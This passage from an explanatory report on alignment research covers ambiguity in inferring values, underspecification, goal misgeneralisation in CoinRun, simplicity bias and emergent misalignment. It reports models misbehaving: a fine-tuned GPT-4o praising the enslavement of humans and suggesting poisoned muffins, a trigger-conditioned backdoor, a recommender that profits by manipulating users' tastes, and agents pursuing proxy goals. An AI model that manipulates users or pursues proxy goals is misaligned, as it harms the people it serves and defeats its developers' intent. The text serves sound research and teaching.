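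The problem persists in recent work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats constant rewards as the main source of ambiguity in learning from several imperfect demonstrators. One of its remedies is to name a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse than the demonstrators' policies. This is sensible, but a person has to judge that the baseline is worse, because the demonstrations do not show it.

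When behaviour is optimal, much of the ambiguity about values either doesn't matter or can be reduced. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), point out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, but that repeated experiments can reduce the remaining uncertainty. If Anna always does what is best for her, offering her many pairs of foods will reveal her ranking. But if she might be anti-rational, we can't tell whether the same experiments have revealed her ranking or its reverse.

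Many methods allow for random mistakes through a formula known as Boltzmann rationality. For two foods, the probability that Anna takes the cake is

P(cake) = e^(βd) / (1 + e^(βd)),

where d is the reward for cake minus the reward for an apple, and β measures how reliably she follows her rewards. If she takes the cake on 73% of days, then βd is about 1. That fits β = 1 and d = 1, but it also fits β = 2 and d = 0.5, and it fits β = −1 and d = −1, in which case she prefers apples. Standard methods require β to be positive, which excludes the last reading.

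This requirement is a small example of a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake that cannot be inferred from observed behaviour. Almost everyone would accept the requirement, but Anna's lunches are not the evidence for it.

### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when someone uses it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea and shows which kinds of data are sufficient for which uses. Most kinds are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

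Comparisons without random error give only the order of someone's preferences. If Ben always ranks cake above fruit and fruit above bread, we cannot tell whether he would choose fruit or an even gamble between cake and bread. Noisy comparisons can be more informative, because Ben will make more mistakes when two options are close in value. This works only if his mistakes follow the formula we assume.

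Rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can lead to different behaviour in a new one. Suppose Ben regularly orders a "surprise dessert", which is cake half the time and an apple otherwise. His orders depend on the average reward of the two, so a reward of 1 for cake and 0 for an apple explains them as well as the reverse. If the kitchen runs out of cake, Ben still has a reason to order the dessert under the second explanation but not under the first. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for most kinds of data, if an action has different consequences in the new environment, the data place essentially no limit on its learned reward there. They add that if the new environment contains very different situations, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

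These results assume that the planner is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the standard models tolerate some errors in this assumption, but that a small error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose Anna chooses cake, which gives her a reward of 1 now, over an apple, which gives her a reward of H in ten years. If each year's delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, her choice shows that H is below about 2.9. An observer who assumes 1% a year will conclude that H is below about 1.1, and will underrate her interest in her health. Her choices also don't show whether her impatience is a mistake or part of what she wants.

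### People infer each other's preferences

In everyday life, people constantly guess each other's wishes and often agree on them, and the person concerned often agrees too. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but the theorem also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

The reply shows that usable normative assumptions exist and that people share enough of them to get along. It gives less reason to think that anyone could write them down. Recognising a face is easy for people but was very hard to program, and recognising that Anna is giving in to temptation may be similar. Agreement is also weaker evidence here than it is for facts, such as whether an animal is a cow, which a third person can check by looking. Two people who agree that Anna's choice was a mistake may only share an assumption.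 People also disagree in unfamiliar cases. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### Models trained on human text

A language model starts with more than bare behaviour and a preference for short programs. Its training text is full of remarks such as "I knew I'd regret the cake", along with novels, advice columns and court judgments in which people explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when people call a choice a mistake. That is a fact about how people write, so the theorem does not prevent a model from learning it. Developers then have to add one normative assumption, that these judgements are a good guide to what people want.

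This seems to be the strongest reply. It makes it likely that a capable model can give a sensible account of Anna's lunches. The account becomes less reliable in situations nobody has written about, where the model has to extend human judgements using its own inductive bias.

However, a model that knows the assumptions may not act on them, just as a fraudster may understand what his victims want better than their friends do and still cheat them. Further training has to connect the knowledge to the model's choices, and good behaviour in that training fits more than one rule, as with safe and "saferous" responses. The model may be doing what users would want on reflection, or what the people who score its answers will approve of.

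The theorem holds for any policy, so it covers developers who try to read a model's values from its behaviour. Unlike Anna's friends, though, developers can look inside. Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She calls, which means she stays in and the better hand wins. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him. A program for the first motive estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call with this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see the difference.

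Reading a program's code can reveal its goals only if a variable named something like "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. A neural network's internal quantities have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent before using them as evidence about the network's goals.

### A few labelled judgements, and the case of clickbait

An AI system may need only a little extra information to infer values from behaviour. If somebody tells it that Anna's choice of cake was a mistake, it can rule out the explanation that she chose fully rationally. Mindermann and Armstrong themselves hope that a system given a few assumptions about planners and rewards could learn the rest from data. The evidence so far is mixed. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which inferred rewards became more accurate as the model of human behaviour improved. They also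 cite an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn that model from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

Armstrong illustrates labelling with a social media company that wants less clickbait in its feeds. Its programmers collect examples, train a network to recognise how users engage with them, label the new candidates it finds, and retrain it. After a few rounds, they run it on every post and check the results occasionally.

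The same procedure would work for pictures of dogs and might well work for clickbait, which is roughly any post that people are likely to click on but would not, on reflection, want to see. But the company's records show only what users clicked on, not what they would want on reflection, so the programmers have to decide which clicks were mistakes. Someone who opens forty celebrity stories in an evening may be wasting her time or enjoying herself. The programmers make such judgements whenever they choose an example, label a borderline post or correct an odd result, and much of this will feel to them like ordinary debugging.

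The programmers' judgement will often be right, because they and the users are people with similar assumptions. The risk is in cases where they differ and in new kinds of post that the labels didn't cover. If the network misjudges these, the company won't be able to tell from its usual measurements. A fall in clicks could mean that the filter has removed posts that people regretted opening, or that it has removed posts they enjoyed. Asking users would help, provided the company decides how far to trust what they say about themselves. It could also write down its assumptions where others can dispute them, as AI developers now do with written alignment targets.

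A few labels can answer the crudest questions, such as whether people generally want what they choose or the opposite, but they aren't enough to determine how strong each bias is in each situation. The sensitivity that Skalse and Abate found suggests that moderate errors in estimating those strengths can matter a great deal.

Behaviour is an even less reliable guide to people's values when the system learning from it can also influence it. An advertisement may lead people to buy something they don't need, and a naive learner will conclude that they wanted it. Mindermann and Armstrong show that manipulation may have a higher expected value even when the system is uncertain about this conclusion. Suppose a recommender can show a user posts worth 0.6 by her present tastes. It could instead make her crave posts that are easy to supply, which would be worth 1 if the craving counts as a real preference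 and 0.55 by her original tastes. If the recommender assigns only a 20% probability to the craving being a real preference, the expected value of creating it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64. This is more than 0.6, so the recommender will change her tastes.

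## Which of many fitting solutions training selects

Anna's observers could not tell which reward function she was following, because several explained everything she did. AI developers choose the reward or loss themselves, but they face a related ambiguity called underspecification. Training is underspecified when several solutions satisfy the training data and objective equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these solutions training selects then depends on inductive bias.

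### Equal scores, different behaviour

The standard reference is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google, 2020). It compared models that scored equally well on ordinary held-out tests and found that they performed differently on stress tests, which probe conditions missing from the ordinary test set. The four versions of the two-weight cow detector differ in the same way.

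The problem does not depend on model size. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that developers can predict a large model's test loss from the scale of its training, but not exactly what the model will be able to do. They give underspecification as one reason. They argue that models with the same loss generalise differently because they run different internal algorithms, so developers need to study those algorithms as well as the loss.

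### The coin at the end of the level

In a system that acts, underspecification can extend to its goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the best known of which uses a simple video game, CoinRun.

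The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for getting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

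The CoinRun designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so the reward was not at fault, unlike in the CoastRunners boat race. The agent scored low on the new levels by the designers' own measure.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, which suggests that it was not completely indifferent to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similarly small margin. An agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps did 3.63% better than the baseline, and the paper suggests that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends may account for the whole difference.

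The agent's goal was less clear than "the end of the level" suggests. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it carried on through in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, even though both had trained on the same levels.

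Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether such an agent has a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, one that it was heading for some reward and the other that it was following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and a path that the first explanation predicts better. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing some reward, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal rests on its competent behaviour.

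Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the test levels, and doing so in more levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

These results are encouraging, but they depend on varying the right feature of the environment. The original training levels varied greatly in layout, which taught the agent to handle obstacles but gave it no information about whether the coin mattered. Even when the right feature varies, a little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese, placing the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent continued to rely on location until that region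 was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

Two more of their experiments show other ways a learned goal can differ from the intended one. In one, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and nothing in its training had made that the wrong choice. In the other, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

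The 2023 CoinRun paper reports that an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") generalised correctly. ACE continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there. This method is useful if developers can collect examples of the new situations in time. The task is also easier than the original one, in which the agent first saw the changed levels in the test.

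According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Most complex tasks meet both conditions, so which goal the system learns depends mainly on inductive bias. The researchers expected it to learn the proxy when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does.

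### Why simple functions are easier to find

One explanation for a bias towards simplicity is that simple functions occupy more of a network's parameter space, the set of all possible settings of its weights. The two rules in the two-weight cow detector, for example, occupy different amounts of this space. If we choose both weights at random between −1 and 1, half of the choices label every training picture correctly. Three quarters of those use the background rule and one quarter use the shape rule, because the background gives the larger signal and determines the label unless the weight on shape is more than twice the weight on background. If we stopped at the first random choice that fitted, we would therefore get the background rule three times out of four.

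In a larger network, a function occupies a larger share of the possible weight settings if it leaves more of the weights free. If each weight were a single bit, a function that requires particular values for 10 of them would occupy 1 in 1,024 of all settings, while one that requires 20 would occupy about one in a million. The same arithmetic gives short programs most of the prior probability in Solomonoff induction.

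In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the effect in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can represent almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights, without training the network, and counted how often each function came up.

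If all functions were equally likely, it would be extraordinary for any of them to come up twice. In fact some came up again and again. The probability of the function in place r of the frequency ranking was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸),

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Over the whole ranking, the formula implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples cannot directly reveal a probability far below one in ten billion.

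All the frequent functions were simple by a measure based on how far a compression method can shorten each function's list of 128 outputs. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. This agreement matters because each measure depends on the language chosen to describe the function. The pattern also appeared in a convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs, although the researchers could test only a sample of the possible labellings.

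The theory behind these measurements gives an upper limit,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximation to the description length of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. According to this limit, a complex function cannot be common. It doesn't imply that simple functions must be common, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument alone does not prove that a network is biased.

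A correlation between simplicity and frequency also does not show that the bias makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the bias. In networks whose units apply a function called tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the test half.

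The networks with the usual strong bias towards simplicity did well when the target function was simple. Those with a weaker bias did significantly worse on the same targets and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. This is good evidence that the simplicity bias itself contributes to generalisation, but only when the target is simple.

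Mingard and colleagues estimate that the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It failed because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

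Mingard and colleagues found that weakening the bias also made networks generalise worse on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could not calculate all the relevant probabilities for networks of that size, so the link to the small experiments is partly an argument from similarity.

A bias towards simple solutions also favours shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on an accidental pattern in the training data. It suggests training a small network on the same data as a check. If the small network does well on a supposedly hard problem, developers should suspect that the data contain a shortcut.

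### From random weights to trained ones

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. This procedure could in principle favour very different functions from sampling weights at random until a network fits the training data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and three co-authors estimated how likely training was to end at a given function, and how likely random weights that fitted the training data were to give the same function. Across several standard networks and datasets, the two probabilities correlated well. The researchers concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of these networks' inductive bias, though it has smaller effects of its own.

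The 2025 paper used this similarity to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random training examples, so one that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues combined these chances with the frequencies from random weights to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends over a thousand training runs for each case.

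The similarity is not guaranteed to hold in general. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which gradient descent would sample weights exactly as Bayesian theory prescribes. One is that the random noise from the batches is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. The choice of optimiser and starting point can also matter, as it did for the two-weight detector. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from the optimiser's biases, which their account leaves out.

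### Weighing accuracy against complexity

The comparisons so far were between solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Developers have more reason to worry when the intended solution fits best but a simpler one fits nearly as well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the balance between two such solutions changes with the amount of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the theory to AI alignment.

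The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's form a region, and as ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For example, if there are two weights, a and b, and the loss is a² + b², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², then b can vary freely and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Each weight that adds a squared term like these to the loss adds one half to λ. Solutions in broad basins, where many settings have nearly the same loss, have a low λ.

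A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ, which spreads probability over all weight settings w. After n samples, it multiplies the prior at each setting by e^(−nℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ(w) is the average log loss on those samples. The total for a region U around a solution u is

Zₙ(U) = ∫ e^(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U.

The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy of the region, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

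−log Zₙ(U) ≈ nℓₙ(u) + λ(u) log n.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

Now let u be a simple, less accurate solution and v a complex, more accurate one, with regions U and V around them. Write Δℓ for the extra loss of u and Δλ for the extra complexity of v, so that both are positive. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds in favour of the simple solution:

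log [p(U) / p(V)] ≈ Δλ log n − n Δℓ.

The simple solution is more probable as long as n / log n is less than Δλ / Δℓ. With a loss gap (Δℓ) of 0.01 and a coefficient gap (Δλ) of 50, Δλ / Δℓ is 5,000, and the more complex solution becomes more probable above about 54,500 samples.

| Samples (n) | Advantage from simplicity (50 log n) | Disadvantage from inaccuracy (0.01n) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
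|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 10 | +335 |
| 5,000 | 426 | 50 | +376 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | +361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | −424 |

Up to 5,000 samples, more data make the simple, less accurate solution more probable relative to its rival. The odds later reverse abruptly, from about e⁴¹ to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 50,000 samples to about e⁵⁰ to 1 against it at 60,000. A developer who watched such a learner up to 50,000 samples would see no sign of the coming change.

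The loss gap is an average over the training distribution, so it is small when the two solutions differ only in rare cases. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a cow on sand, the background rule's log loss on those pictures is 1 higher than the shape rule's, and the coefficient gap is again 50. The learner would then need about 7.9 million pictures, including some 790 of cows on sand, before the shape rule became more probable. If the training distribution contains no cows on sand, the loss gap is zero, and the log-odds for the background rule grow without limit as more pictures from that distribution are added.

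### When the data specify the right behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that perfect specification is not enough. Developers might write a constitution for their model and thousands of pages of detailed guidance, then turn these into training data for which the right behaviour is the single best solution. A Bayesian learner would find that solution with enough data, but with less it may settle on a simplified version of what the developers asked for, which handles most of the training cases and goes wrong in the rest. The behaviour of the maze agent is consistent with this account, since it went to the corner even though its training already favoured the cheese, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure any learning coefficients.

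The argument assumes that the right behaviour is more complex than the alternatives. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this reasonable because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, but they offer no measurements of aligned and misaligned models. A model pretrained on human text may already represent many of those distinctions, which would narrow the gap in complexity. But developers often compress a finished model to run on a phone or a robot, which again gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

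Watanabe's formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as the number of samples grows. The log-odds leave out smaller terms, including some that depend on the prior, and these could matter when data are scarce. The figure of 54,500 is therefore best read as an illustration. More importantly, the result is about Bayesian learners. Applying it to a neural network requires assuming that further steps of gradient descent act like further samples, and neither paper on the subject proves this.

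### A network that generalises and then memorises

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested whether training follows this pattern. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x was a list of eight numbers, and y was a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The eight weights were the same throughout a sequence and made up its hidden task. The network had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. For each network, the researchers fixed a set of M tasks and drew the task for every training sequence from that set.

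Two methods make these predictions well. Ridge regression estimates the eight weights from the pairs seen so far, and works for any task. The other method memorises the M training tasks and gives most influence to those that match the pairs so far. If there are only two possible tasks, one pair may be enough to tell them apart, while ridge regression needs about eight pairs for a good estimate. Memorising is therefore more accurate on the training distribution for any finite M, but it fails on new tasks.

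Networks trained on at most 128 tasks ended up memorising them, and those trained on at least 362 ended up close to ridge regression. Two networks, trained on 182 and 256 tasks, finished between these two outcomes. For the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in their training tasks.

The trade-off between accuracy and complexity explains this detour well. As M grows, memorising needs a more complex solution and gains less accuracy from it. With very few tasks, the memorising solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training goes straight to it. With more tasks, training favours the simpler ridge solution at first and the memorising solution later. To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated learning coefficients by sampling weights near those of each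 trained network and averaging the rise in loss. The coefficients of the memorising networks increased with M and passed that of ridge regression at roughly the number of tasks where the detour began. Above 32 tasks they unexpectedly levelled off, which may mean that those networks had not completely memorised their tasks.

In this experiment, most people would want the simple solution, because it also works on new tasks. For any finite M, memorising is the unique best solution on the training data, but above the threshold training did not produce it. Carroll and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that specifying a unique solution may not be enough to make training produce it, though here the failure was welcome. They also show that what a network does on new inputs can depend on when its developers stop training.

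Above the threshold, however, the results disagree with the Bayesian theory, which implies that networks should eventually memorise any finite number of tasks. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks never stopped using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, been trained too briefly or become less able to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here, but their analysis did not settle which explanation is right.

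Some networks instead move towards lower complexity. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a simpler rule that works on new ones, as happened in experiments with modular arithmetic. The two main terms of Watanabe's formula cannot explain this move. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms might, but researchers understand those less well.

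## How narrow training changes a language model's wider behaviour

The CoinRun agent's training was consistent with two goals, but the examples used to fine-tune a language model are consistent with many more rules, including rules about subjects the examples never mention. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Researchers discovered it by accident and published the finding in February 2025. It has since become the main test case for how values generalise in language models.

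### Insecure code and its controls

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, came across the effect while studying how much language models know about their own tendencies. They collected 6,000 requests for simple code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. When they asked the fine-tuned model to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code a 15 and its own alignment a 40. The alignment score made the researchers curious, so they asked the model some ordinary questions.

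The fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested muffins containing antifreeze to a user who was tired of her husband, although its fine-tuning data didn't mention husbands or the future of humanity. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger group, while the original model almost never did.

The control experiments help narrow down the cause. The table combines results from The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by Evans (2025), one of the researchers.

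| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% on the selected questions (GPT-4o) |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | Practically none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching purposes | Practically none |
| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Few |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Only when the trigger is present |
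| Number sequences from a model told to be evil, full of numbers such as 666 | Present when questions resemble the training format |

The teaching condition is the most informative because the model learned to write exactly the same code, and only the request changed. The request affects what the reply implies about whoever wrote it. A programmer who gives a novice flawed code without mentioning the flaw is harming the novice, but the same code is helpful if someone requested it as an example for a security class.

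The effect also differs from jailbreaking, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Evans reported that the insecure-code model still refused most such requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. During training, its misaligned answers and its insecure code both became more frequent gradually, rather than all at once.

Larger models seemed more susceptible. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. GPT-4.1, a later model, showed it more strongly than GPT-4o. Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants, also showed the effect. When the researchers put the same questions to both in a coding format, base models showed it more than assistants did.

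### A model that gives only bad medical advice

Before publishing, the Truthful AI team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) take the experts' failure to predict the results in this pre-registered survey as evidence that the field poorly understands the inductive biases of language models. Pre-registration matters because many people find the results natural once they have heard them.

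A model trained on bad medical advice could learn either "give bad medical advice" or "give bad advice", since both rules fit the data. Soligo and colleagues built a model that had learned the narrow rule and compared it with one that had learned the broad rule, to find out why training produces the broad one.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. In an early version of the experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Broad misalignment still appeared when five-sixths of the examples were good advice on other subjects. It disappeared only at about twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

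The researchers therefore penalised change elsewhere directly. In outline, they minimised

L = L(medical) + λD,

where L(medical) is the usual log loss on the bad medical answers, D measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from those of the original chat model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one common form is the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability for a token and q the new model's. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the new model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The texts used for the penalty included both good and bad advice on other subjects, so the model had to keep its original reluctance to give bad advice there.

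With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a network can represent the narrow rule. With a weaker penalty, the model appeared to have no general misalignment, but broad misalignment emerged when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model. The model had learned the broad rule, but too weakly for it to show in its answers before the scaling.

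The researchers made a narrow and a general version of each of three small additions to the same chat model. One addition was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activations (the values it computes while processing text). The other two were low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, one much larger than the other. The researchers then compared the narrow and general versions on the medical data.

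Efficiency means reaching a low loss with a small change to the network. The researchers multiplied each addition by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The general versions reached a lower loss than the narrow ones, usually with a smaller change.

For stability, they mixed random noise into each addition x, using

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result combines 0.8 of the original with 0.6 of the noise. At every level of noise, the loss rose faster for the narrow versions. Such robustness resembles the broad basins favoured in singular learning theory, though it isn't the same measurement as a learning coefficient.

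They also started from a narrow version, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical advice. The model returned to the broad rule. Comparing the losses alone is not quite fair, because the narrow model had also been trained to satisfy the penalty, and an additional requirement usually makes the original loss worse. That could explain its higher loss. But if the narrow solution had been just as good without the penalty, further training should have left the model there.

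### Why a condition has a price

A model gets better at giving bad medical advice when it learns a broad rule of giving bad advice, including about money. The broad rule is simpler because it does not need the condition "if the question is medical", but simplicity alone does not explain why it has lower loss on medical questions.

One hypothesis concerns the way log loss punishes confident mistakes. Suppose that a model with the broad rule gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.8. A model with the narrow rule gives it 0.95 when it recognises a question as medical, which happens 95% of the time, and 0.001 when it doesn't. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.90. But its average loss is

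0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.39,

compared with −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for the broad model. Nearly all of the difference comes from the few questions it misclassified. A question about jaw pain might count as medical or dental, and a model that has to decide whether its rule applies will sometimes hedge or get it wrong. A model with no condition never has to decide.

A good objection to this is that language models are excellent at recognising medical questions, and in doubtful cases a model could assume that the rule applies. It would then give bad advice on borderline subjects such as dentistry, but it would have no reason to admire dictators. The added complexity of a condition can explain why a sharp boundary around medicine is hard to learn, but it explains less well why the behaviour spreads so far beyond medicine.

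Evans offers a simpler account, which doesn't require the broad rule to fit the training data better. Each update makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because malice makes the training answers more likely. A change confined to coding questions would be enough, but every example is malicious, so none counteracts the change when it affects other subjects. This fits the trigger experiment, where the training data also included good behaviour and the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

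Neither account explains why a single adjustment could make a network broadly malicious. This probably comes from pretraining. In novels, news reports and arguments on the internet, someone who does one kind of harm often does others, so a general notion of a bad character helps a model predict text. Soligo and colleagues found that their general solution affected predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

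### How well the effect holds up

Several papers from 2026 question parts of this account. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment can be undone as easily as earlier work suggested. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round of bad advice produced broad misalignment, as expected. Forty examples of good advice were enough to remove it, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back.

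The model recovered rapidly largely because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. However, they reproduced the effect itself, so their results weaken the claim that it can be quickly reversed more than the claim that it exists. They also failed to find a consistent link between misaligned behaviour and the sudden turns in the adapter's weights that earlier researchers had reported as its signature.

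Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads unevenly and predictably beyond the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its activations on the requests it would be trained on, then measured how far its activations on each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). For models without the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

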